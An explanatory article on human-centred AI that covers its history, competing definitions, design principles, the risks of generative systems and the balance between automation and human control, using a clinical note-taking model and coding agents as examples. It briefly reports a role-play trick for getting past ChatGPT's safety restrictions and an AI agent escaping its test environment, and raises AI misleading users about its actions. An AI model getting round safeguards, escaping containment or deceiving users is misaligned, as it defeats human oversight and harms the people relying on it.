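# Human-centred AI: design principles and the risks of generative systems

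## What human-centred AI means and where the idea came from

Human-centred AI is an approach to building artificial intelligence that aims to augment people's abilities, keep them in control and earn justified trust. It grew out of human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and its advocates present it as an alternative to focusing on technical performance alone. Much recent work on it concerns generative models, which produce text, images, code or other content. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are generative models that produce text.

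In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention a language model that helps physicians take clinical notes. The physician is the user, but the notes also affect the patient, the family, the hospital's administrators and the insurer, who may never use the model. Suppose the model drafts a note from a recording of the consultation, and the physician then asks it whether a new drug is safe to take with the patient's existing ones. Most of the risks of generative systems can arise in that one appointment.

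The draft may record a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned. This is a hallucination, which is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. If the model is not sure enough about the drug question, the physician might prefer that it decline to answer, which is called abstention. If it does answer, a trustworthy statement of confidence would help. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The system lacks robustness if the physician rewords the question, or asks it again an hour later, and gets the opposite answer. Robustness means that performance holds when wording, data or conditions change, or when someone repeats the same question.

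The physician probably cannot tell where the allergy came from. This is opacity, the inability of users, overseers or developers to see why a system produced an output. Transparency is information that lets people understand a system, whether through disclosure by the developer, an explanation of a particular output or an inspection of the model's internals. The drafts may also be less accurate for patients with a strong regional accent. Bias here means unjustified systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people. A recording of a private conversation may also be stored on a software company's servers.

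Another risk is that the physician may become less careful. Hospitals rely on the physician's signature as human oversight, which means that a person monitors the system and can intervene or overrule it. But after forty good drafts in a week, the physician may only glance at the next one. Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency that leads to it. The stakes are higher if the system also sends the prescription to the pharmacy, because it is then an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and taking actions. Controllability, the ability of people to steer, stop, correct and reverse what a system does, is especially important with an agent.

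Whether the physician benefits is a separate question, and two terms distinguish the possible benefits. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. If a physician writes better notes with the model's help but makes some good drafts worse by editing them, there may be augmentation without synergy. A physician who has relied on drafts for years may also write worse notes when the system is down. Human agency, a person's capacity to form their own judgements and goals and to act on them, underlies these measurable effects. The patient's agency is also at stake, since it is hard to contest a note one has never seen.

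### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. If a draft note so far ends with "allergic to", the model might assign "penicillin" a probability of 40%, "peanuts" 10% and thousands of other tokens a tiny probability each. Software often picks the token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

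The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts in training. In the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Ziems and colleagues point out that many of the people who wrote that text do not know that developers have used it. Later, paid annotators label data and rank the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answer they preferred more likely.

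A high probability therefore means that a continuation fits the patterns reinforced in training. Such continuations are often true, but the basic procedure does not compare the word "penicillin" with what the patient said. Developers can add such comparisons, and current systems search the web, consult documents and write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which removes many errors. They still generate the answer token by token, from parameters that do not store facts or reasons in a form a person can simply look up.

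### From extending the intellect to human-centred AI

The ambition to augment people is much older than these models. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" that people should set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work that prepares for thought. He had logged his own working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as hunting for data and plotting graphs. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in the report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as a single system that designers could improve as a whole. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its work. Later advocates of human-centred AI mostly write as if the partnership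 should last.

Human-centred design came next. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, traces it to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when firms still designed computers mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else. Designers such as Donald Norman proposed starting from the user's needs. The engineer Mike Cooley, who had watched draughtsmen move from the drawing board to computer-aided design, argued in *Architect or Bee?* for technology that would preserve workers' skills, which new machines tended to erode. The design method eventually became an international standard, ISO 9241-210, last revised in 2019. Under the standard, a team studies the people who will use a system and the setting in which they will use it, specifies their requirements, produces a design and evaluates it against those requirements,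 repeating earlier steps where the evaluation shows they need revision.

Researchers still disagreed about how much a computer should do unasked. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question in public twice in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the screen responds within a tenth of a second. One of his examples plotted about 1,500 films as dots that the user filtered with sliders. He argued that people who can see what is happening and feel in control will take responsibility for their decisions.

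Maes thought this suited trained professionals with tidy data. She argued that the web was vast, unstructured and always changing, that its new users were untrained, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. Her group had built software agents that learned a user's interests and acted on them. One of them haggled over second-hand CDs. Its owner might tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out for most of two months. Maes conceded that people who delegate give up some control and learn less, but she did not mind never learning to repair a car so long as a mechanic was always available.

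By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer in their views than the title of the debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must understand an agent and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could do useful work out of sight if the interface stayed predictable. He still opposed software that poses as a person, which he believed deceives users and undermines their responsibility. He drew an argument from an accident at the second debate. A colleague had photographed it with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly every picture was unusable because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed the man who held the camera, himself for not explaining it, and perhaps the manufacturer. Hospitals that buy note-taking software face the same division of blame,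 with more at stake.

The phrase "human-centered artificial intelligence" was in print by 1999, but it did not become the name of a movement until two decades later. Xu, a human-factors researcher, dates Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI to 2018. In 2019 Xu published a framework that joined technology, human factors and ethics. Shneiderman argued in a 2020 article that high levels of automation and human control are compatible.

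### One name, several definitions

Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, collected the definitions in use at the time. The most widely used was Shneiderman's, in which human-centred AI amplifies, augments and enhances human performance "in ways that make systems reliable, safe, and trustworthy". Stanford's institute wants AI to augment people's abilities, address society's needs and "draw inspiration from human beings". In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI asked for a commitment to use AI "in the service of humanity and the common good". A 2025 paper by Desolda and colleagues, quoted by Xu, defines human-centred systems as those designed, developed and evaluated "by involving users in the process".

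These definitions describe different kinds of thing, despite their similar wording. Desolda's is mainly about a design method, and an inspector could check it by asking who attended the workshops. The Commission's group states a set of values. *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges*, a 2023 statement by Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and others in a group of 26 experts, uses the phrase for a goal for the whole field, with an agenda that runs from human well-being to government oversight. The note-taking model could meet one of these definitions and fail another. If physicians helped to design it, the method was human-centred, even if their notes got worse. A tool could also follow the Commission group's values by treating every patient fairly, without any patient or physician having had a say in it. Shneiderman's definition is the most open to empirical testing, because it specifies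 a result, better human performance from reliable systems, and a trial can show that performance did not improve.

The definitions in the collection also disagree in substance. Xu's 2019 definition includes making technology "more like human intelligence", and Stanford's includes taking inspiration from human beings. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his book and papers, treats imitating people as a legitimate goal for science but a frequent mistake in product design, where users may be better off with something comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Frank and Virginia Dignum, two AI researchers whose 2020 definition Schmager and colleagues also list, want the system itself to take account of the people its actions affect. The system would then do some of the work of looking after people, which Shneiderman would leave to the designer and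 the user.

Critics have concluded that the term is too loose to guide anybody. Schmager and colleagues found that roughly two in three of the 109 papers they reviewed did not define it. Capel and Brereton (2023), who mapped research using the phrase or close variants, reported "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate such systems. According to Xu, their map covers more than 250 studies and has four main themes: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, teamwork between people and AI, and ethics. The studies range from algorithms that model human behaviour to projects in which the people affected take part in the design. Capel and Brereton arranged them along two axes, one running from work led by human values to work led by technology, the other from systems at the design stage to systems in use. They selected papers by their wording, so the map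 is strongest as evidence about the label. It would miss much of the research that has the same aims but goes by other names.

Other critics object to particular words. *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023) calls the promised empowerment "nebulous" and argues that the people who promise it tend not to ask first whether users had any choice about taking part. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political, and finds that the discussion leaves out this political side. Both complaints apply to the clinic, where a hospital can consult its physicians at length about the design of a note-taking tool without asking them or their patients whether they want one.

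Xu replies that scholars share a common understanding despite their varied definitions. He says they agree that human-centred AI is a guiding principle for design and a counterweight to technology-centred development, and that AI should enhance people's abilities instead of replacing or harming them. Xu is defending a field he helped to found, but the review by Schmager and colleagues independently supports him, since they also found augmentation and human control in most of the definitions. This common understanding is too general to settle hard cases. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator provided that people keep the final say, while Shneiderman has warned that calling AI a teammate itself puts human control at risk, and both positions are consistent with that understanding. Xu also concedes that the field's principles overlap, sometimes conflict and are difficult to turn into requirements.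 The vagueness matters least for specific claims, such as that a given design helps physicians to catch invented allergies, because an experiment can test them however human-centred AI is defined.

The neighbouring field of AI alignment tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend, mostly by training and testing the model itself. Human-centred AI also considers the interface, the user and the workplace. For example, a note-taking model could behave exactly as its developers intended, yet be used in a hospital where nobody has time to read its drafts. The two fields overlap in model training, where Ziems and colleagues want developers to consider human concerns from the choice of data onwards, instead of leaving them to a late round of alignment.

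## The principles, their moral grounds and the risks they answer

Most versions of human-centred AI can be reduced to three principles: trustworthiness, controllability and augmentation. A system is trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it, whether or not they do. The physician with the note-taking model may trust it simply because its drafts read well, but fluent prose is poor evidence of accuracy, so the designer has to provide better evidence. Shneiderman's proposals, which Xu summarises, include testing for errors and bias, keeping records that investigators can follow after a failure, and submitting the system to outside auditors.

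To keep AI systems controllable, Xu wants designers to build in ways to override them or fall back on another mode. Xu also wants the people in charge to understand the situation and have the authority to make the final decision. A physician who may reject any draft but has ninety seconds per patient has too little time to use that authority.

To augment people, a designer has to work out which parts of a task they do badly. Xu credits people with judgement, creativity, empathy and ethical reasoning, and expects AI to make up for their limits in memory, attention and data processing. That division may not last, because machines keep improving at the abilities it assigns to people, but the principle does not depend on it. A designer can check for augmentation by comparing, for example, the notes physicians write with and without the model.

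A system can satisfy one principle and fail another. A note-taking model that never made a mistake could still leave physicians unable to write a note themselves, and a model they controlled completely might save them no time.

### Longer lists

Xu lists nine guiding principles. Two are augmentation and controllability, and a third, human-led collaboration, in which people set the goals and AI assists, is close to controllability. Four more specify what trustworthiness involves: transparency and explainability, accountability and responsibility, safety and reliability, and ethical alignment, under which Xu places fairness and privacy. The last two, user experience and sustainability, do not clearly fit under augmentation, controllability or trustworthiness.

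Xu's 2019 framework, a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, groups the same concerns by the expertise they require. Technology determines what a team can build, human factors covers how people and AI should interact, and ethics covers what the team ought to do and why. Xu predicts that neglecting ethics will lead to harm to people, neglecting human factors to poor adoption, and neglecting technology to little innovation. Some concerns involve all three. A physician can get a useful explanation of a draft only if engineers can extract one, the physician can understand it, and somebody has decided that the hospital owes the physician an explanation.

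The best-known official list comes from the expert group that advised the European Commission, which received more than 500 comments on a first draft before the group issued its final guidelines in April 2019. The group set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human control, and respect for people's ability to decide for themselves
- safe and robust technology
- protection and sound management of personal data
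- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of people in all their variety
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for what the system does

The EU list makes trustworthiness the overall goal and human control one of the conditions for it, whereas the three-part scheme puts them side by side. This difference is mostly one of arrangement, since a designer who leaves out human control fails to meet either. The two differ more importantly on augmentation. Under the first EU requirement, AI should empower people and allow them to make informed decisions, but none of the seven requires that people perform better with it. A hospital could work through the whole list and end up with notes no better than before. But the EU group gives privacy and fairness a requirement each, which makes them harder to overlook than as parts of Xu's ethical alignment.

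Such lists rarely explain how to trade one item against another. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* that the literature typically presents reliability, fairness, privacy and similar properties as goals that a system should meet all at once. They interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, most of them in industry, and found organisations in very different positions. In one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while officials were still writing the policies for it.

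### Six risks and the principles that answer them

The table below starts each row with what a person loses when the risk materialises.

| Risk | What the person can no longer do | Principle that answers it | Typical design response | How researchers measure success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Rely on a statement without checking it | Trustworthiness | Tie answers to source documents; let the model abstain | Share of answers that are false; share declined; calibration |
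| Opacity | See why the system produced an output, or contest it | Trustworthiness | Disclose how the system works; explain outputs; inspect the model's internals | Whether people with the explanation catch more errors |
| Bias | Count on being served as well as other people | Trustworthiness | Broaden the training data; test each group separately | Gap in error rates between groups |
| Privacy loss | Decide who learns what about them | Trustworthiness and controllability | Collect less data; ask for consent; allow deletion | How much personal data an attacker can recover |
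| Weakened oversight | Notice a wrong output or action in time to stop it | Controllability | Require approval for risky actions; provide stop and undo | Share of planted errors that the overseer catches |
| Loss of skill | Do the task well when the system is down | Augmentation | Have the person try first; schedule practice without AI | Performance without the system, before and after long use |

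Matching each risk to a single principle is a simplification. Opacity, for example, also weakens control, because a physician who cannot see where an invented allergy came from cannot fix the cause. The differences in the last column also affect what developers learn about their products. Developers can measure false answers, gaps between groups and data leaks largely on their own computers, as often as they like. The other three risks show up only in studies of people, and a loss of skill may take years to appear.

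### Moral grounds

Advocates of these principles appeal to dignity, autonomy, human capabilities and the common good, often together, although the four can support different conclusions. Dignity is the worth people have simply as people, which others may not trade away for some benefit. The IT Law Wiki's *Human-centric AI* reproduces the EU's definition of the term, which combines respect for fundamental rights with a dignity that gives human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status". On this ground, a hospital may not secretly record a patient, however much the recording would improve care.

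Autonomy is the ability to run one's life by one's own judgement. It supports honest disclosure and user control, and it makes consent important, since a patient who knowingly agrees to be recorded has exercised autonomy.

The capabilities view, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. It is the natural moral ground for the principle of augmentation. It leaves open whether a lost skill matters if the tool that replaced it is always at hand. Pattie Maes, who did not mind that she had never learned to repair a car, would presumably say it often does not matter.

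The common good covers conditions that everyone shares, such as a public that can believe what it reads, and it can justify asking individuals to bear some burden. Suppose a hospital wants to keep its recordings to improve the model for later patients. The common good is a reason to keep them, and capabilities are another if better notes lead to better health. The hospital would still need consent to respect autonomy, and some uses of the recordings might violate dignity even with consent.

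In *ChatGPT*, Sison, Daza and colleagues (2023) used the human-centred approach to judge the chatbot a few months after its release. They treat ethics as the science of human flourishing and chose the approach because it puts human well-being first and treats technology as a tool for enhancing human agency. Most of their moral argument is about truthfulness. People normally assume that what others tell them is true, and organisations and societies depend on the resulting trust. A language model's fluent output can convince readers whether or not it is true. Sison and colleagues conclude that the main danger of ChatGPT is its use as a "weapon of mass deception" by students who cheat, propagandists and criminals. They cite a test in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, gave the chatbot 100 false narratives and got eloquent false text 80% of the time.

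They also find four failures of human-centred design. The developers had not settled who was liable for harm, had not sufficiently respected users' privacy, had put the model's training objective ahead of people's well-being, and had released the product without adequate outside oversight. The privacy criticism is odd because it rests on how "creepy" some conversations were, whereas most privacy concerns are about what happens to the data.

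The argument supports valuing truthfulness well, but it gives less support to their claim that ChatGPT "cannot be aligned" with truth. A calculator has no interest in truth either, and its answers are reliable. The chatbot they describe, with no internet connection and poor arithmetic, is also long out of date. Sison and colleagues tell users to beware, on the grounds that a model cannot take responsibility. This fits poorly with an approach that expects designers to protect people from predictable mistakes, although the paper also calls for more testing by developers. They warn that overdependence erodes skills, yet hope that writing with AI will turn out like statistical software, which by one account led students to do more statistics.

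### Who counts as the human

One objection to human-centred AI is that "the human" usually means the customer or the user, and seldom the other people affected. When a hospital buys a note-taking system, the hospital is the customer and the physician is the user, but the system also affects the patient. Sison and colleagues similarly overlook the effects on the Kenyan workers who reportedly gave feedback during ChatGPT's training. They mention the workers only to explain why ChatGPT's output is not more offensive, and do not discuss how the work affected them.

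Ziems and colleagues describe this work in more detail. The people who test and moderate models often spend long periods looking at toxic or disturbing material, which raises concerns about their mental health. Annotators supply the "human preferences" used in training, but a manager or client often chooses which values to prioritise. Even users have little influence over how developers design the models. If so, the objection understates the problem, since the industry does not put users at the centre either.

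Defenders reply that the approach already covers everyone affected. The sixth EU requirement, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2019) summarises it, treats society at large and the environment as stakeholders throughout a system's life. Ziems and colleagues count data workers, developers, users and indirect stakeholders such as patients among the humans concerned. They admit that no formula determines which indirect stakeholders should come first, but they suggest asking who lacks a voice in the design, who is most likely to be harmed now or later, and who might benefit in unplanned ways.

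The reply shows that human-centred AI can include these people, but a team with a deadline can still consider only the customer. The team's measurements are a better guide to whom it considers than its stated principles. If a hospital counts the minutes its physicians save but never checks the notes for errors that could hurt patients, the objection holds for that product.

Other critics accept that all people count but question why moral concern should stop there. In *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Luuk Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok (2025) argue that humans caused the climate crisis by consistently putting themselves at the centre. AI adds to the damage, for instance because mining lithium for batteries uses huge amounts of water and can irreversibly harm local ecosystems. Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok want developers to start from the whole biosphere, which includes all the ecosystems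 that support life on Earth. *Biospheric AI* (2024) similarly objects that most sets of AI principles emphasise human good and few consider the environment, which might permit AI to harm animals.

Human-centred AI was a reaction to technology-centred AI, as Stellinga and colleagues concede, which partly explains why it gives little weight to animals. Its founders aimed to put people ahead of machines rather than ahead of animals. The EU definition also calls for consideration of nature, other living beings and future generations. But it describes those living beings as "part of the human ecosystem", and Xu explains sustainability as a way of supporting human well-being. Both formulations protect nature most clearly where people need it, and they offer little to farmed animals such as chickens. A system that helped a farmer keep more chickens in less space could be trustworthy, controllable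 and very good at augmenting the farmer's abilities.

The Montréal Declaration, a set of AI principles quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, would count against such a system, because it requires that AI "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". But extending moral concern beyond humans creates new conflicts. For example, Stellinga and colleagues describe an AI acting on behalf of the biosphere, an underwater drone that finds and kills crown-of-thorns starfish to protect the Great Barrier Reef. They propose several centres that support one another, but this does not settle which should give way when they conflict. Their objection to the three principles still holds, because none of the three protects animals for their own sake. A designer who thinks that animals matter needs a fourth principle, and can add one without giving up the others.

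### When the principles conflict

Xu mentions conflicts between privacy and personalisation and between explainability and performance. Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 draft notes, 100 of them for patients with a strong regional accent, and finds serious errors in 12 of those (12%) and in 36 of the other 900 (4%). An auditor who does not know which patients have the accent sees only the overall error rate of 4.8% and no sign of bias.

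To find the gap, the hospital has to record something about its patients that may reveal their ethnic or national origin. Sison and colleagues mention the opposite remedy, "fairness through unawareness", which means removing sensitive information from a model's inputs. That would fail here because the accent would still be in the recording, and the auditor could no longer detect the problem. Small groups make the conflict worse. If the sample included only 25 patients with the accent and three of their notes had errors, the rate would still be 12%, but the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points either way, so the auditor could not tell it from 4%. The auditor would need more data about these patients, who are also the easiest to identify because there are so few of them.

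The hospital could ask volunteers to state their background and record mock consultations, keep this test data separate from the medical records, and publish only the totals for each group. This respects autonomy, and the system never has to store anyone's origin in daily use. But it costs money, and the patients who most distrust the hospital are probably the least likely to volunteer, so the test may miss some of the people it is meant to help. If the hospital collects nothing, it protects everyone's privacy, but patients with the accent still bear the errors.

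User control can conflict with safety, and Sison and colleagues give advice that supports both. They tell creative writers that they can get around ChatGPT's safety restrictions through role-play, for example by asking it to pretend to be the head of a drug cartel. But they also want the developers to watch for such tricks and block them as soon as possible. They describe OpenAI's response in 2023, which was to let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour within broad limits and to seek the public's views on what those limits should be.

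The same problem arises in the clinic when the system blocks a prescription because two drugs interact dangerously. The physician may know that the patient has taken both for years without trouble. If the physician cannot override the block, the patient goes without a needed drug, but if overriding takes one click, the block will soon stop protecting patients. A reasonable compromise is to let the physician override it for this patient after recording a reason, while only the hospital can switch the check off for everyone. The hospital's decision should face more scrutiny because it affects far more people.

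Bosch and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea for AI in software engineering. They hypothesise that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match its ability to check and contain what the AI does. Too much authority for the checks in place would create danger, and too little would cause needless friction. They derived the hypothesis from their interviews and leave quantitative testing to later studies.

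## High automation together with high human control

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation, ranked by how much authority the computer has. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers the person every option at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, decides whether to report at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

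A designer using this scale chooses a single level, and each step towards automation reduces the person's control. Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting", though he admits he repeated the idea in his own writing. The US Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. That year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. For example, a hospital's software could gather test results automatically and leave the choice of drug to the physician. Shneiderman thinks this refinement still implied that full automation is the goal.

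### From one dimension to two

To argue that automation and human control are compatible, Shneiderman treated them in 2020 as separate dimensions. One of his examples of a design that is high on both is the camera in a phone. It sets the aperture and focus by itself and corrects for a shaking hand, while the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to choose what to focus on. (That feature might have saved his colleague's photographs of the 1997 debate.)

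Airbags have high automation and low human control because nobody could react fast enough to inflate one during a crash. Shneiderman puts anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons in the same quadrant because they also have to act faster than a person can. Nobody can intervene if they go wrong, so he calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Automatic gearboxes also belong here, but because changing gear is predictable enough that drivers rarely need to intervene.

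Piano playing has high human control and low automation. People play the piano, cycle and bake partly for the pleasure of getting better, and a machine that played the piece for them would take that pleasure away. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both dimensions. A device can therefore have little automation and still be very dangerous, as land mines are.

The target quadrant, which combines high automation with high human control, is for complex and poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. Shneiderman illustrates it with four designs for a device that gives patients morphine after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount and is low on both dimensions. A more automated version varies the dose with the time of day and readings from body sensors, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design adds human control through a trigger that the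 patient squeezes, and it needs a safeguard against overdoses, typically a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours. In the target design, the patient still squeezes a trigger, but software works out a suitable dose from the patient's condition, the device explains why it limits the drug, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

### Too much automation and too much control

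Even in that design, the patient cannot take as much morphine as they like. Shneiderman regards both extremes as dangerous, and his main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be pitched too steeply into the airflow. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both accidents. Boeing had not described MCAS in the manual or trained pilots to override it, which Shneiderman attributes to the designers' belief that it could not fail.

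That explanation is incomplete. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an erroneous nose-down command from MCAS and correct it promptly. Boeing was relying on human control but had not given the pilots the knowledge they needed to exercise it. MCAS was also a small piece of automation for an airliner. The amount of automation seems to have mattered less than whether the pilots knew about MCAS and how to stop it.

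Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which Shneiderman thinks we should regard as design failures. His remedy is often an interlock, a device that blocks an action under dangerous conditions. Pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground, and some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Like MCAS, an interlock lets a sensor overrule a person, but it only blocks a specific action, whereas MCAS repeatedly acted on its own and pilots did not know why.

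### Tools or teammates

In his 2022 book, Shneiderman offered designers four metaphors to replace popular ones that he thinks mislead them. He prefers supertools to intelligent agents, tele-bots to teammates, active appliances to social robots, and control centres to assured autonomy. A supertool, such as the phone camera, greatly extends what its user can do and leaves the user in charge. A tele-bot, such as a surgical robot, is a machine that a person operates from a distance or with more precision than bare hands allow. An active appliance, such as a dishwasher, runs by itself once the user has chosen a setting, and needs no face or personality. In a control centre, people supervise many automated devices at once, as the hospital staff do in the morphine example.

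Shneiderman's refusal to treat computers as teammates is the most disputed of these choices. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," he wrote in 2020, in reply to Matthew Johnson and colleagues. He argues that designers who stop thinking of computers as partners will make better use of what computers do well, such as displaying large amounts of information, and will make it clearer that people are responsible.

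In practice, the two sides want similar machines. Johnson's group asked for machines that people can observe, predict and direct, while Shneiderman asks for designs that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable. Shneiderman also supports his case with an article on the "deadly myths" of autonomy that Johnson co-wrote. They still disagree mostly about the effect of calling a machine a colleague. A nurse who expects software to feel responsible for a mistake, as a human colleague would, may check it less.

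Xu accepts that describing people and AI as teams could weaken human control, but thinks AI is now more than a tool. Earlier machines acted only on instructions, whereas an AI system can start an action itself, adapt to the situation and infer the user's state. His compromise, "tool + collaborator", treats the person and the AI as two agents in one system, with the person in charge. This describes current AI agents better than calling them appliances does, but it depends on whether the person can stay in charge when the AI does most of the monitoring.

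### Three designs of a coding assistant

Autocomplete suggests a programmer's next line or two of code. A supervised agent takes an instruction, such as "let customers change their delivery address", edits a separate copy of the program and shows the programmer each change for approval. An unattended agent gets the same instruction in the evening, edits the live program and leaves a summary for the programmer to read in the morning.

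| Design | Automation | Human control | Features that set its automation | Features that set its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Low | High | Predicts only a line or two | Shows each suggestion first; ignoring one costs nothing |
| Supervised agent | High | High | Plans the work, edits many files, runs tests | Previews, approval of risky steps, a stop button, undo |
| Unattended agent | Very high | Low | Does all this and also releases the result | No preview or approval; the programmer learns of errors afterwards |

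These designs are roughly at levels 4, 5 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The scale mainly measures who decides, so the supervised agent is only one level above autocomplete, even though it may do hours more work. This is a good reason to treat automation and human control as two separate dimensions.

The two agents may run on the same model. They differ in their permissions and interface. Shneiderman listed most of the relevant features in 2020, combining the visible, reversible actions of direct manipulation with progress indicators and a report on completion. The programmer could regain much of the control over the unattended agent, without watching it overnight, by keeping it out of the live program and making it save each step. Undo can restore a deleted file but cannot recall an email that the agent has sent to ten thousand customers, so approval matters most for actions that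 cannot be reversed.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

The phone camera and the supervised agent show that high automation need not reduce human control. The claim that automation and control are independent is stronger, since it would mean that designers could raise automation as far as they liked without affecting control. Shneiderman concedes that researchers still need to develop objective measures of both, so nobody can test this claim precisely yet.

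More automation can reduce human control, even when the tools for control stay the same. Suppose a programmer can review 400 lines of code an hour. A change of 40 lines takes six minutes to review. If a better model produces 4,000 lines from a more ambitious instruction, the review takes ten hours, and the programmer will probably skim. The programmer then has less control, despite having the same previews and undo buttons. Shneiderman himself expects that proven designs can have more automation and less human supervision. He also lists the loss of skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant as unsolved problems, and automation can weaken control through both.

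A user can control a decision without making it. Someone who can see where the camera has focused, and can move the focus, controls it even when they leave it alone. A defender of the older scale could argue that the camera still involves a trade-off, because it chooses the aperture while the user chooses the subject, and the four stages of 2000 could already describe this division of labour. That argument assumes that only whoever makes a decision controls it. The user keeps control over the camera's choices only while they can notice a bad one and have time to change it. Under those conditions, good design can increase both automation and control, but without them, more automation does reduce control.

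### When the system is faster or knows more

People can control a system that acts too fast for them to follow by deciding beforehand how it should act or by correcting its mistakes afterwards. Engineers decide in advance which collisions should set off an airbag. Trading algorithms have caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. These methods fail when nobody foresaw the situation and the harm is irreversible.

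Human control is harder when the system is more accurate than the person. Sometimes people can check an answer they could not have found, for example by running software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. A prescription may have no such check. Suppose a model chooses the right drug for 95 patients in 100, and the physician alone would do so for 85. Overruling the model at every disagreement would reduce the number to 85, while never overruling it would leave the number at 95 but make the physician's authority irrelevant. Overruling helps only if the physician can tell which of the model's answers are wrong, and researchers run experiments on human oversight to measure how often people can.

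People might still control the goals. A patient who knows no pharmacology can say that staying alert matters more than being free of pain. But a system that knew far more than its users could influence what they want, or mislead them about what it had done. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction, and expects many current trends in AI behaviour to reverse, perhaps suddenly, in sufficiently capable systems.

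### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they argue, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as Faisal quotes them in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). In effect, they accept the old trade-off between automation and human control for the most capable systems, where the gap between AI and human ability may be too wide for any interface to restore control.

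Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the proposal. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each only after showing they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman do not specify where to set that limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They mention "a real competitive cost" to OpenAI from pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment.

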